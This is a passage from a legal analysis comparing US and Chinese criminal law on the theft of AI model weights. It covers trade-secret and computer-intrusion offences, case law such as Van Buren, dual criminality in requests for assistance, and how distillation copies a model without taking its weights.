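Still, Chinese assessors have sometimes produced modest valuations. They valued a licence for the chip code that Guo copied at about 2.3 million yuan, which would put him in the lower tier today. According to the Shanghai guide, assessors usually price an ordinary licence, which leaves the owner free to license others, so the 100 million dollars spent on training doesn't count directly. A defence lawyer would argue that the developer never licenses its weights and that any fee is guesswork. The developer's best evidence against this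 would be a real contract, such as one with a cloud company that hosts its model.

If the engineer delivers the file, the company runs it and the court treats his copying as theft, the loss attributed to him is the developer's lost profits or the licence fee, whichever is higher. The same figure applies to the managers if they planned the theft with him. If they only accepted the file afterwards, the Interpretation counts only lost profits, which could be hard to prove. Several American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not offer their services in China, so the company could argue that none of its customers would have bought from the developer and that the developer lost nothing.

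The prosecutor would then turn to the company's illegal gains, which under the Interpretation include the profit from using the secret. If the company made a profit of 2 yuan per million tokens, it would reach 300,000 yuan after 150 billion tokens and 3 million yuan after 1.5 trillion. A popular chatbot could pass both amounts. A start-up that sold answers below cost to win customers might claim that it had no gains, but the Interpretation lets courts multiply sales by a "reasonable profit" instead of relying on the company's accounts. The Interpretation does not list the money a company saves by not training a model as an illegal gain, whereas American law counts avoided research costs when setting the maximum fine.

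The company might also argue that most of its profit came from its own servers and staff. *Trade Secret Adjudication Trends of the Supreme People's Court IP Tribunal (2025)*, by Zhao Ye (2026), a lawyer in China, covers how the court handled this argument in eight civil cases. The court attributed all of the profit to the stolen technology in five of them, mostly where the business could not have existed without it, and between 20 and 75 percent in the other three. A company that sells a stolen model's answers resembles the first group, though a criminal court might be more cautious.

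If the engineer posts the weights online and the secret is lost, the court may consider their development cost. For weights that cost 100 million dollars to develop, the loss would be about 730 million yuan, over 240 times the threshold for the higher sentencing tier. The maximum sentence would still be ten years, and actual sentences tend to be much shorter. In a case from the prosecutors' 2026 collection, three men used their former employer's secret recipes for carbon-nanotube catalysts and published them in a patent application. Assessors valued the recipes at 37.4 million yuan. The court in Zhenjiang sentenced two of them to three years and nine months and the third to three years and six months.

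### Evidence the developer would have to supply

The developer holds most of the evidence that the weights are secret and valuable. The Shanghai guide advises victims to give the police evidence that the secret exists, that they own it, and that the suspect had access to it and disclosed or used it. Cases usually depend on three expert opinions, which address whether the information was public, whether the suspect's copy matches it, and how large the loss is. Even if the developer submits its own opinions, the police should commission new ones after opening a case.

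To show secrecy, the developer would need to list everything it had published about the model and prove that this did not include the weights. Its training logs and saved checkpoints would show how it had produced the weights. Prosecutors looked for similar evidence in a Shanghai case about silicon-wafer purchases, also in the 2026 collection. The suspect claimed that he had disclosed only general figures. The prosecutors visited his former company several times and reconstructed how its staff had compiled the data from scattered records. For secrets with a foreign connection, the guide instructs officials to check whether the experts also searched foreign-language databases.

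The developer would also need its contract with the engineer, its access rules and the logs of his copying. The logs prove both the theft and the developer's efforts to prevent it.

To prove a match without sending two terabytes of weights to the Chinese police, the developer could send a hash, a short code calculated from the file that is different for practically any other file. If the file in Shenzhen has the same hash, it contains the same weights. But the hash would not match if the engineer had stored each number in half a byte to shrink the file. The developer could then supply a small random sample of weights from different parts of the model, and an expert could round them in the same way and compare them with the suspect's copy.

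Evidence of value would include invoices for computing time, staff costs, sales figures, and any licence contracts or forecasts. In the nanotube case, the prosecutors discussed with the assessors whether to value the recipes by cost, market price or expected income, and accepted expected income. A developer should be ready to defend its valuation method as well as the final figure.

All of this requires the developer to give sensitive information to a state it may suspect of wanting its weights. Under Article 21 of the Interpretation, a party can ask for protection such as signed confidentiality undertakings, and the court closed the wafer trial to the public. Neither measure would reassure a company that feared China's intelligence services more than the thief. Such a company might prefer to give the evidence to American prosecutors and let them decide how much to include in a request.

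Chinese trial courts may also want more proof of secrecy than the developer expects. In five of the 11 published trade-secret judgments that Zhao reviewed, the Supreme People's Court reversed a lower court that had rejected the owner's whole claim. The lower courts' mistakes included applying too strict a test of secrecy and demanding too much evidence. All 11 were civil cases, and criminal trials require a higher standard of proof.

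### Secrets supplied to parties outside China

Amendment XI also added Article 219-1, which punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides trade secrets for institutions, organizations or people outside China. The sentence is up to five years in prison, or at least five in serious circumstances, with a maximum of 15 under Chinese law's general limit on fixed terms.

The basic offence under Article 219-1 has no threshold of loss or gain. The 300,000-yuan threshold matters only for the heavier sentence, because the 2025 Interpretation uses the same test to decide which Article 219-1 cases are serious. An engineer in China who gave a rival weights worth 1 million yuan would therefore face up to three years in prison if the rival was Chinese and at least five if it was American.

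In the first case of this kind in Shanghai, Zheng earned only 2,062.40 yuan, about 280 dollars. He had worked as an equipment engineer at a data-storage company until 2020 and had promised to keep its secrets. He then became a paid expert for a consulting firm. In February 2022 he answered questions by telephone from a client he knew was outside China, using what he remembered and what he had learned from former colleagues. According to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Conviction Under China's Version of the Economic Espionage Act* (2024), the Pudong court sentenced him to two years and six months in prison and fined him 10,000 yuan. Guo, who had copied chip code with an estimated licence fee over a thousand times Zheng's earnings, did not go to prison.

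The Pudong court also read the article broadly. Under its reading, "foreign" institutions include those in Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan and the Chinese branches of foreign companies. An American company's Shanghai office would therefore be a foreign recipient, even if the weights never left the city. A defendant who was never told about the foreign client still counts as knowing if he should have realized the client was foreign and did not care.

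Other published convictions follow a similar pattern. In the wafer case, a purchasing manager earned about 3,600 yuan by describing his company's suppliers in a video call for a foreign consultancy. In Ningbo, two people obtained battery research and business plans from a technology company's staff, partly by bribery, and sold them to a foreign client for more than 210,000 yuan. Both cases concerned industries in which China competes with the United States, as it does in AI.

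### The link to American prosecutions

Some lawyers regard Article 219-1 as China's answer to the US Economic Espionage Act. While the draft was open for comment in 2020, a Beijing trade lawyer who gave only his surname, Xu, called it "a tit-for-tat provision against the US" (Zhou, *China sharpens economic espionage penalties in ‘tit-for-tat provision’*). Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s Draft Amendments to Criminal Law Include U.S. Economic Espionage Act Provision* (2020) more cautiously suggested something similar, noting that, by the US Justice Department's count, 80 percent of economic-espionage prosecutions since 2018 had alleged a benefit to the Chinese state.

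The timing and the resemblance between the two offences support this view, but it is an inference by outside lawyers. China's highest court and prosecution office give fair competition and better protection of trade secrets as the reasons for the article. Chinese lawmakers may also have both resented the American prosecutions and used them as a model. The foreign clients are unnamed in the published cases, so these cases can't show whether prosecutors use the article mainly against Americans.

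The Chinese offence is broader than the American one. China IP Law Update notes that Article 219-1 covers any foreign beneficiary, while section 1831 requires a foreign government or a body it controls. The publication also quotes Mark Cohen, an American specialist in Chinese intellectual-property law, who warned that when a joint project broke up, Chinese companies might seek an advantage by accusing their foreign partners of stealing secrets.

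### Why the example case rests on Article 219

Article 219-1 covers trade-secret theft for recipients outside China, so it would not apply if an American developer's weights were stolen for a company in Shenzhen. Section 1831 covers theft for governments other than the American one. The strongest case for a charge under it would be theft for a Chinese military laboratory, but Article 219-1 would not apply there either, because the recipient is in China.

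An American prosecutor could still ask Chinese officials to keep the recipient foreign when they transpose the case to China. But the officials would then have to treat a Chinese company as foreign, which would give them an easy reason to decline. The prosecutor also doesn't need this argument, because Article 219 covers the same copying and receipt if the loss or gain reaches 300,000 yuan, and the weights of a $100 million model should pass that threshold. Only a much smaller theft would need Article 219-1.

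In the reversed variant, Beijing would cite Article 219-1 because the weights went to an American company. The American official would compare the facts with section 1832, since a private American company is not a foreign government. Section 1832 sets no minimum loss, so stealing even a low-value secret could qualify. But China's request would have to describe the engineer's intent to benefit someone else and his knowledge that the developer would be harmed. A Chinese prosecutor might otherwise omit these details because Article 219-1 does not require them.

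### Foreign victims in published cases

The text of Article 219 protects American and Chinese owners equally, but published criminal cases offer only modest evidence of how it works in practice. The clearest case in the Shanghai guide involves the American drug company Pfizer. Wu, a researcher at a Shanghai company that did work for Pfizer, swapped colleagues' hard disks to steal chemical structures. In 2011 he published 89 of them online to appear more accomplished, and experts matched 88 to Pfizer's. The court sentenced him to three years and six months, and an appeal court upheld the judgment in 2014. But the reported loss of 2.68 million yuan was the Shanghai company's, not Pfizer's.

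The victim in the sunroof case appears to be the Chinese arm of Inteva, a car-parts supplier from Michigan. An employee took its designs to a competitor, which made more than 12 million yuan in net profit from them. The court fined the competitor 4 million yuan and sentenced the employee to five years in prison. That is a long sentence for these cases, but the secrets came from an employee in China, and the owner had a business there that could work with the police.

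Chinese prosecutors also enforce foreign companies' trademarks. The Typical Cases of 2025 include convictions for counterfeiting Lego's and Universal Studios' trademarks. Unlike those trademarks, a trade secret isn't registered, so its owner has to prove that the information qualifies as one.

The example case differs from all of these because the theft took place abroad and the beneficiary is a Chinese technology company. It is much more like an earlier theft of wind-turbine software. In 2011, an employee of the American company AMSC in Austria copied source code from a computer in Wisconsin and passed it to Sinovel, a large Chinese turbine maker. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, but no Chinese criminal case against the company is publicly known. This gives an American developer reason to doubt that a complaint would lead to a prosecution, though one old case cannot prove that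 Chinese police would ignore a theft of weights, especially because the law has since become stricter. Chinese authorities choose which model cases to publish, and those cases do not include complaints that police turned down.

### Acts that begin abroad

Articles 6 to 8 of the Criminal Law determine whether China can prosecute a theft that starts in California. Article 6 applies Chinese law to any crime whose act or result occurs on Chinese territory, whatever the victim's nationality. It therefore covers the managers, who accept and run the weights in Shenzhen, and the hacker in the intrusion variant, who types his commands in China.

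The engineer copies the weights in the United States. If he is a Chinese citizen, Article 7 applies Chinese law to his crimes abroad, although the authorities may decide not to pursue him if the maximum sentence is three years or less. If he is an American, a Chinese prosecutor would have to argue that part of his crime took place in Shenzhen, where he delivered the file and the company used it. That argument is strong if he planned the theft with the managers and weak if he sold the file to a middleman in California who later took it to China.

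Article 8 covers foreigners who commit crimes abroad against the Chinese state or its citizens. It does not cover an American developer's loss, but it matters in the reversed variant if American managers bought a Chinese developer's weights without leaving California. The offence must carry a minimum sentence of at least three years, so only the serious form of Article 219-1 qualifies. Article 8 also has its own dual criminality rule, which requires that the conduct be punishable where it took place. That rule would not protect the managers, because knowingly buying a stolen secret is a crime under section 1832. Their lawyers might argue instead that a company is not a "citizen", or that the developer's loss was private rather than an injury to the state.

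These articles matter if China prefers to handle the case itself, though they do not affect the comparison of offences when it answers an American request for evidence. Article 14 of the 2018 Assistance Law allows China to refuse a request when its own authorities are already investigating or trying the same crime. A Chinese investigation of the managers could therefore give the developer a real chance of seeing them punished, and also give China a lawful reason to keep the server records in the country.

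## Computer-intrusion crimes in both countries

Both the United States and China punish people for breaking into computers, and these offences protect almost any kind of data. A hacker who copied the weights could therefore be guilty even if the weights were not a trade secret, for instance because the developer had let hundreds of employees copy them freely. A prosecution under section 1832 or Article 219 would fail in that case.

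An intrusion is also simpler to prove. The developer needs its access logs and a way to identify the copied file, such as a hash, but not expert opinions on what the industry already knew. Security still matters to some extent, because prosecutors in either country would have a weak intrusion case if the developer had left the file on a server that anyone could open without a password.

Computer-intrusion offences apply well to outsiders who steal model weights. They apply poorly to insiders in the United States, where the Supreme Court narrowed the main statute in 2021, but may apply better to insiders in China.

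### The American offences

The main U.S. federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits "a variety of computer-related conduct" (Berris 2023, *Cybercrime and the Law*). Two of its offences fit weight theft. 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2) covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Section 1030(a)(4) covers anyone who gains such access knowingly and with intent to defraud, and by doing so furthers the fraud and obtains something of value.

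The definition of a "protected" computer includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. A developer's servers qualify because they handle requests from customers across the country. A training cluster with no internet connection probably qualifies too, because the developer uses it to make a product for sale.

In the intrusion variant, an outsider in China enters the developer's network with a stolen password and copies the weights. He commits the (a)(2) offence once he obtains information, and probably also the (a)(4) offence, since he poses as an employee to get a valuable file. Anyone who sold him the password with intent to defraud may be guilty under section 1030(a)(6). But the CFAA has no general offence of supplying hacking tools, so a person who sold him a program that exploits a software flaw would normally be liable only for helping him or conspiring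 with him.

The CFAA defines "damage" as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying a file does not count. If the hacker deleted the access logs to hide the theft, that would be damage, and a prosecutor could add a charge under section 1030(a)(5). Intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison if it causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the system.

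### When access becomes a felony

A first offence under section 1030(a)(2) carries at most one year in prison. That would not be enough to allow a search in the United States on China's behalf, because section 3512 requires conduct punishable by more than one year.

The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than 5,000 dollars. The second condition may involve trade-secret law, because the other crime could be theft under section 1832, but the first and third do not require the information to be secret. A hacker who sells the weights to a company meets the first condition. One who posts them online out of conviction still meets the third, because the weights are worth more than 5,000 dollars.

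In *United States v. Batti* (2011), the defendant had copied files from an advertising agency's computers, including footage for car commercials. The footage had no market price, and a federal appeals court accepted its production cost as a measure of its value. On that reasoning, a US prosecutor could value stolen weights by the 100 million dollars spent on training. Chinese assessors may not count that spending directly when they estimate a licence fee.

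Section 1030(a)(4) carries up to five years in prison without any of these conditions. Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum sentences as the completed offences, as they do under section 1832.

### Hackers and computers abroad

The hacker in the intrusion variant never enters the United States, but the computers he breaks into are there. In *United States v. Ivanov* (2001), a federal trial court in Connecticut applied the CFAA to a man who broke into a Connecticut company's computers from Russia. The court reasoned that the harm occurred in the United States and that Congress had meant the statute to cover such intrusions.

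American prosecutors have taken the same approach with China. A US Department of Justice (2022) indictment concerns Jia Wei, a member of a Chinese military signals unit based in Beijing, and a multinational company with servers in northern Illinois. It alleges that the company limited network access to employees and other authorized users. An indictment for weight theft would need a similar allegation, because access can be unauthorized only if it is restricted.

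The CFAA also protects computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communication. A server in Hangzhou could be a protected computer if a Chinese developer used it to sell its model's answers to American customers. A person in California who broke into that server to copy unpublished weights could therefore face prosecution in the United States, even if the Chinese government had not requested it.

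### The three offences in Article 285

China's main intrusion offences are in Article 285 of the Criminal Law. Paragraph 1 makes it a crime to break into computer systems in the fields of state affairs, national defence construction, or advanced science and technology. Entering is enough, even if the intruder copies nothing and causes no loss. The maximum sentence is three years.

Paragraph 2 of Article 285 of China's Criminal Law protects systems not covered by paragraph 1. If the circumstances are serious, it is a crime to break into a system, or use other technical means, to obtain data that the system stores, processes or transmits, or to take illegal control of a system. The sentence is up to three years, or three to seven years if the circumstances are especially serious. Paragraph 3 applies the same penalties to people who supply tools made for intrusion or illegal control, or who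 supply any tool knowing that someone will use it for such a crime. Since a 2015 amendment, companies can also be guilty under Article 285.

Chinese law is broader than the CFAA because it makes supplying intrusion tools a separate crime. In May 2022 a court in Wuxi gave a company owner named Ding a suspended sentence of 18 months for reselling software that got past a short-video platform's firewall and collected user data without permission. If he had sold a program for copying weights from a developer's servers, Chinese prosecutors could have charged him for the sale itself, while American prosecutors would have had to connect him to a particular buyer's crime.

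Paragraphs 1 and 2 require a violation of "state provisions", which means national laws and certain rules of the central government. The Cybersecurity Law prohibits breaking into other people's networks and stealing network data. Rules from 1997 on the security of international networking also forbid entering computer networks or using their resources without permission. A Chinese official answering an American request would ask whether the hacker would have violated state provisions if the developer's servers had been in China.

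### Which paragraph protects an AI developer

The words "advanced science and technology" in paragraph 1 seem to describe a company that trains frontier models. Chinese government policy treats AI as a strategic technology, so a prosecutor could argue that an intrusion into a leading laboratory threatens national interests as well as the company's profits.

Paragraph 2 nevertheless seems the better fit for a private company. The State Council's 1994 regulations on computer system security gave priority to state affairs, economic construction, national defence construction, and advanced science and technology. When the legislature wrote Article 285 three years later, it omitted economic construction, which suggests that it did not want paragraph 1 to cover ordinary commercial systems, even important ones. A company that sells access to a chatbot is a commercial business, even if its research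 is advanced.

The answer might change for a laboratory that trains a model for the military or under a state research programme. Under a 2011 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecution office, a court in doubt about the technical question must refer the case to the authority responsible for computer security at provincial level or above, which in practice is part of the police. The court then decides based on that authority's findings and the facts.

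Paragraph 1 is even less likely to cover a foreign developer's systems. The 1994 regulations apply only to systems inside China, and the words "state affairs" and "national defence" in paragraph 1 most naturally refer to China's own. Chinese officials could still treat the developer as if it were a Chinese company when considering an American request, but paragraph 2 would then be more likely to apply, as it is in a domestic case.

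Breaking in to copy weights can be a crime under either paragraph, so the choice between them matters less for dual criminality than for the sentence. Read literally, paragraph 2 excludes systems that paragraph 1 protects, so classifying a developer as part of the more sensitive field could lower the maximum sentence from seven years to three, unless prosecutors also charged a more serious offence such as trade-secret theft.

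### The thresholds

The 2011 interpretation sets thresholds for the serious circumstances that paragraph 2 requires, and an offender needs to reach only one of them. DigiChina's *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases of Endangering Computer Information* (2011) contains the Chinese text and an English translation.

| What the court counts | Serious | Especially serious |
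|---|---|---|
| Login details for payment, securities or other online financial services | 10 sets | 50 sets |
| Other login details | 500 sets | 2,500 sets |
| Computer systems illegally controlled | 20 | 100 |
| Illegal income | 5,000 yuan | 25,000 yuan |
| Economic loss | 10,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |

Courts may also treat other circumstances as serious. *Interpretation stiffens penalties for hackers* (Cao and Zhao, 2011) reported that offenders could face up to seven years in prison.

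These amounts are much lower than those for trade secrets. Under Article 219, a first offender must cause a loss, or make a gain, of at least 300,000 yuan. Under Article 285, a loss of 10,000 yuan or a gain of 5,000 yuan is enough. If the company in Shenzhen paid the hacker 25,000 yuan, about 3,400 dollars, his income alone would make the circumstances especially serious, and nobody would need to estimate a licence fee.

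A hacker who did the work for free would be harder to prosecute, because the list has no threshold for the value of the data and the prosecutor would have to show economic loss. The interpretation defines this as direct loss to the user plus necessary spending to restore data and functions. A defence lawyer could argue that copying destroys nothing, so nothing needed restoring. The prosecutor would answer that replacing stolen passwords and rebuilding a compromised network restores the system's functions, and that this would easily cost more than 10,000 yuan.

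A two-terabyte file usually sits deep inside a company's network, so the hacker might also have met another threshold on the way to the weights. If he took control of 20 servers or stole the login details of 500 employees, the circumstances would count as serious even without proof of a monetary amount. The court could also use the general category of other serious circumstances, but an American request should not depend on it when the developer has invoices and logs.

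### Damage under Article 286

Article 286 punishes damage to computer systems, including deleting or altering data, interfering with a system's functions and spreading viruses. The penalty is up to five years in prison if the consequences are serious, and more than five if they are especially serious. Under the 2011 interpretation, consequences count as serious if they include 10,000 yuan in losses or 5,000 yuan in illegal income, among other measures. Because these thresholds are low, a prosecutor might be tempted to charge someone who copied model weights with damage.

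Yu Gaizhi and Song Can (2023) observe in *破坏计算机信息系统罪罪量要素的界定* that Chinese courts tend to use Article 286 of China's Criminal Law as a catch-all. They argue that the conduct must harm the normal operation of the system, and they would drop illegal income as a measure because a person's earnings don't measure how badly a system was harmed. On their view, a hacker who copied the weights and left every server running would not be guilty under Article 286, but he might be if he also wiped the logs on 20 servers.

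American law reaches much the same result, since copying is not damage under the CFAA either. If a request described both the copying and the deletion, officials in either country could match the two acts separately.

### *Van Buren* and the employee with a valid login

The CFAA covers two kinds of improper access. An outsider accesses a computer "without authorization". Someone allowed to use the computer "exceeds authorized access" by using that access to obtain or alter information that he "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Until 2021, American courts disagreed about whether an employee exceeded authorized access by opening a file he was allowed to open, but for a forbidden purpose.

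The Supreme Court answered this question in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant with access to a state law-enforcement database. According to Ankney's *SCOTUS*, the FBI had a man named Andrew Albo offer him 5,000 dollars to search the database for a licence plate. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, but his department's rules allowed searches only for police work, and a jury convicted him under section 1030(a)(2). The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three on 3 June 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*.

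The dispute was largely about the word "so". The government argued that Van Buren was not entitled to get the information in those circumstances, in exchange for a bribe. The majority read "so" as referring only to how he got it, which was through a computer he was permitted to use. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes the resulting test, "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", which asks whether a person can or cannot enter a part of the system. IPWatchdog (2021) quotes the Court's conclusion that the provision does not cover people with "improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them".

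The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalize ordinary breaches of office rules, such as reading the news on a work computer. Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought that whether someone is entitled to do something usually depends on the circumstances. For example, an employee who may pull the fire alarm if there is a fire is not entitled to pull it to delay a meeting.

The engineer in the example case is in nearly the same position as Van Buren, since he may open the file but not take it away. When he opens it to copy it for the managers in Shenzhen, he exceeds his authorization on Thomas's reading. On the majority's reading he does not, because he is allowed to open the file, so neither section 1030(a)(2) nor (a)(4) covers him. The Congressional Research Service notes that people charged with stealing trade secrets can often be charged under the CFAA too. After *Van Buren*,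 a CFAA charge is much less likely for an employee who uses his own login to open a file he is allowed to see.

### How the developer's access controls change the result

A developer can let an engineer query the model and run experiments through an internal interface while blocking him from reading the raw weight file. If he gets around the block and copies the weights, he obtains information from a part of the system that is off-limits to him, which the Supreme Court has said the CFAA covers. The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends would therefore make theft harder and also bring more insiders who steal weights under the CFAA.

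It is less clear whether a written rule alone can put a file off limits, because the Court left open in a footnote whether its test depends only on technical limits or also on contracts and policies. Lawfare reads another footnote, which compares the Court's interpretation with the ban on selling passwords, as a suggestion that the test might depend on authentication, such as getting past a password check with the right credentials. If the developer's policy barred the engineer from ever opening a folder of weights but his login still worked on it, a prosecutor could bring the case, though *Van Buren* gives the engineer a good argument that the folder was not closed to him.

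Some state laws are broader than the CFAA. Section 502 of California's Penal Code punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system and, without permission, takes or copies data from it. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the access itself need not be unauthorized. The engineer's conduct fits this offence, which carries up to three years in prison. A federal prosecutor could not charge it as a crime of its own, but it can matter when China asks the United States for a search.

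### Guiding case 36

Guiding Case No. 36 from China's Supreme People's Procuratorate, the country's highest prosecution office, points to the opposite conclusion. Prosecutors are expected to follow it in similar cases, but it does not bind courts.

Gong Xu worked for a large internet company in Beijing that prohibited its staff from viewing or downloading data unrelated to their work. In 2016 she gave Wei Menglong, a former colleague, the account, password and login token she had been issued for an internal system. He logged in repeatedly from elsewhere and downloaded data, which his business partner, Xue Dongdong, sold online. They earned 37,000 yuan, above the threshold for especially serious circumstances. A Beijing court convicted all three of illegally obtaining data under Article 285 and sentenced them to about four years each.

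In its commentary, the prosecution office defined intrusion as entering a system against the victim's will. This includes entering without permission or beyond its scope, even if the person doesn't defeat any technical protection. Logging in with an account, password and token beyond their authorized scope is therefore intrusion. The 2011 interpretation similarly treats a program as an intrusion tool if it can get past security measures and obtain data without authorization or in excess of it.

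The outcome of the case is consistent with American law on those facts. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the CFAA convictions of a former employee of a recruitment firm. His associates, who had also left the firm, had used a current employee's login to download the firm's data. The court held that they acted without authorization, because the firm had withdrawn their access and the current employee could not restore it. If an employee of an AI developer sells her password to a hacker, both countries can probably punish the hacker for intrusion and the employee for helping him.

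The engineer in the example case does not lend his account to anyone. Whether Article 285 covers him depends on how broadly one reads the commentary. A prosecutor would argue that the developer authorized him to open the file for his work, so opening it for a rival exceeded that authorization and went against the developer's will. His lawyer would answer that he was authorized both to log in and to read the file, and that he broke his contract by taking the copy away after he had lawfully entered the system.

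The defence has the better reading of the case's facts, because an outsider did the downloading there, but the commentary's wording supports the prosecution. Prosecutors could also rely on paragraph 2's reference to "other technical means", for example if the engineer used a script to evade limits on copying. Chinese prosecutors may prefer Article 219, which has a higher maximum sentence. Guo, who copied chip code with his administrator account, was convicted of trade-secret infringement.

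### Buying and hosting stolen data

The CFAA punishes unauthorized access to computers and does not make it a crime to receive data that someone else copied. The managers in Shenzhen load the file onto their own servers, which they are entitled to use. They would be liable under the CFAA only if they had conspired with or helped a hacker.

China's 2011 interpretation fills this gap. Article 7 covers people who know that data came from an illegal-acquisition offence and buy it, transfer it, sell it for someone else or otherwise conceal it. If they make at least 5,000 yuan from this, courts convict them of concealing the proceeds of crime under Article 312 of the Criminal Law. At 50,000 yuan the circumstances count as serious, and the sentence rises to between three and seven years. The data need not be a trade secret, but if the engineer's copying was not illegal acquisition under Article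 285, the managers cannot be convicted this way either.

Article 9 of the interpretation treats some people who knowingly help as accomplices, as the 2025 Interpretation does for trade secrets. These accomplices include people who earn at least 5,000 yuan by providing internet access, server hosting, storage or technical support.

A company may still avoid trial in China. Bird & Bird's *China Reports First Case of Corporate Non-Prosecution for Data Protection and Cybersecurity* describes how prosecutors decided not to charge a company after finding that it had put adequate compliance measures in place. The conduct is still an offence, so a decision not to prosecute should not by itself defeat dual criminality, but the theft of an American developer's weights could lead to a Chinese investigation without a conviction.

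### Treating weights as data

Article 285 mentions data but not its value or importance. Some Chinese scholars think the law still focuses too much on the computer that holds the data. Yang Zhiqiong argues in *我国数据犯罪的司法困境与出路* that the older computer offences have overshadowed crimes against data. Yang proposes that courts protect data security as a separate interest consisting of confidentiality, integrity and availability. This would suit model weights, because copying them harms only their confidentiality and leaves the computer working normally.

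Another Chinese article, *大模型刑事风险的数据犯罪规制模式*, applies the idea to large AI models. It covers the criminal risks of generative models in general, not weight theft in particular, and argues that they are essentially risks to data. It would apply data offences to a model's inputs, computation and outputs, and sort the risks into three levels of severity. It also proposes a new offence of illegally processing data, with penalties that rise with the harm.

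The proposal would matter most for the company that runs the stolen model. Article 285 punishes obtaining the data and Article 312 punishes buying or concealing it, but neither makes using it a crime in itself. The proposed offence of illegal processing, if broad, might cover each day the company runs the model for customers. American law would have no close equivalent, so an American official would have to match the charge by relying on the company's possession or copying of the weights under section 1832. The offence is only a proposal, so prosecutors in China still have to use Articles 285, 286 and 312.

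### The 2026 draft law on cybercrime

In January 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security published a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law for comment. It would add duties and administrative penalties but leave Articles 285 and 286 unchanged. Under Article 66 of the draft, conduct that amounts to a crime would lead to criminal liability under the existing law.

Some provisions would still affect a company with stolen weights. Article 21 prohibits knowingly buying, moving or concealing data that comes from online crime or other online offences. Article 19 prohibits providing cloud services or leasing computing power to people known to be breaking the law online. This could cover a firm that rents AI chips to the thieves. Neither article sets a minimum amount. The police and other regulators could impose fines of up to ten times the illegal income, or up to 500,000 yuan if there was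 little or no income, and in serious cases detain people for up to 15 days. These are administrative penalties, so they could not establish dual criminality.

The draft also provides for international police cooperation in Article 52, which covers crimes committed from abroad, or through foreign networks, against China, its citizens or its institutions. It also covers Chinese citizens who commit online crimes abroad that Chinese law prohibits. If the engineer in California were a Chinese citizen and his copying counted as such a crime, Article 52 could cover him. It does not mention the intrusion variant, in which a hacker in China attacks an American company. American investigators would still rely on the 2000 Agreement and the 2018 Assistance Law for that case. The draft leaves its effective date blank.

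### Whether the offences match in each variant

In the example case, the engineer has a valid login and copies a file he is allowed to open. After *Van Buren*, an American prosecutor has no good CFAA charge to put in a request, so it hardly matters whether China has an equivalent. Even if Chinese officials considered his conduct intrusion under their broader reading, that would not make it an American offence. The request should rest on section 1832, which Article 219 matches. The same is true for the managers, because receiving the file is not a CFAA offence.

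U.S. and Chinese law match most closely when the thief hacks into a computer system to take the weights. Obtaining information without authorization and for gain is a felony under the CFAA. Breaking into a system and obtaining its data is a crime under Article 285(2) of China's Criminal Law once the hacker earns 5,000 yuan or causes a loss of 10,000 yuan. Chinese officials might not have to treat the conduct as if it had happened in China, because the hacker typed his commands there. They would still have to accept that Article 285 protects computers abroad, but nothing in paragraph 2 limits it to Chinese systems.

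If the managers in that variant hired the hacker, they are conspirators under American law and accomplices under Chinese law, so the offences match. If they instead bought the file from him afterwards, China can punish them for dealing in stolen data, but American prosecutors need section 1832. They would then have to prove that the weights were a trade secret, which they don't have to do to convict the hacker. A request about everyone involved should therefore cite both statutes and describe both the break-in and the sale.

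If the case were reversed, Beijing might cite Article 285 against an engineer who copied a Chinese developer's weights. An American judge deciding on a search under section 3512 would find no CFAA offence if the engineer was allowed to open the file. Section 1832 would cover the copying as long as the weights were a trade secret. If they were not, the judge could look to state law. California's offence would meet the requirement that the crime be punishable by more than one year in prison, but section 3512 does not specify which state's law applies when the actual crime happened in Hangzhou. The Chinese authorities would have their best argument for using California law if the search were of the American company's offices there. A judge in a state without such an offence might refuse the search.

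## Copying a model by querying it

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Unlike the engineer in the example case, the copier does not get the original model's weights. Distillation is therefore much harder to bring under either country's criminal law than taking the weights, though politicians and newspapers often call it theft.

### How distillation works

Suppose the company in Shenzhen has never met the engineer. It sends questions over the internet to the developer's model, which runs on the developer's servers. The model returns text, such as a solved equation or a piece of working code. The company saves the questions and answers, throws out the bad ones and trains a model it already has on the rest.

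If the question is $x$ and the answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the training program adjusts the company's weights, $\theta$, to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the company's model gives to each token of the stored answer, so a smaller $L$ means the model is more likely to answer as the developer's does. The developer's weights shaped that answer, but they are not in the formula, and the company never holds them.

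The company ends up with a different file, perhaps with a different number of weights. Neither a hash nor a sample of the weights would match, so the evidence that could convict the managers in the example case would prove nothing here. Distillation also can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project it describes, university researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

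Researchers have recovered small parts of some commercial models' actual weights by sending chosen inputs through the public interface and analysing the probabilities it returned. Anyone who did this would have part of the secret itself, but far too little to run the model.

### The accusations of September 2026

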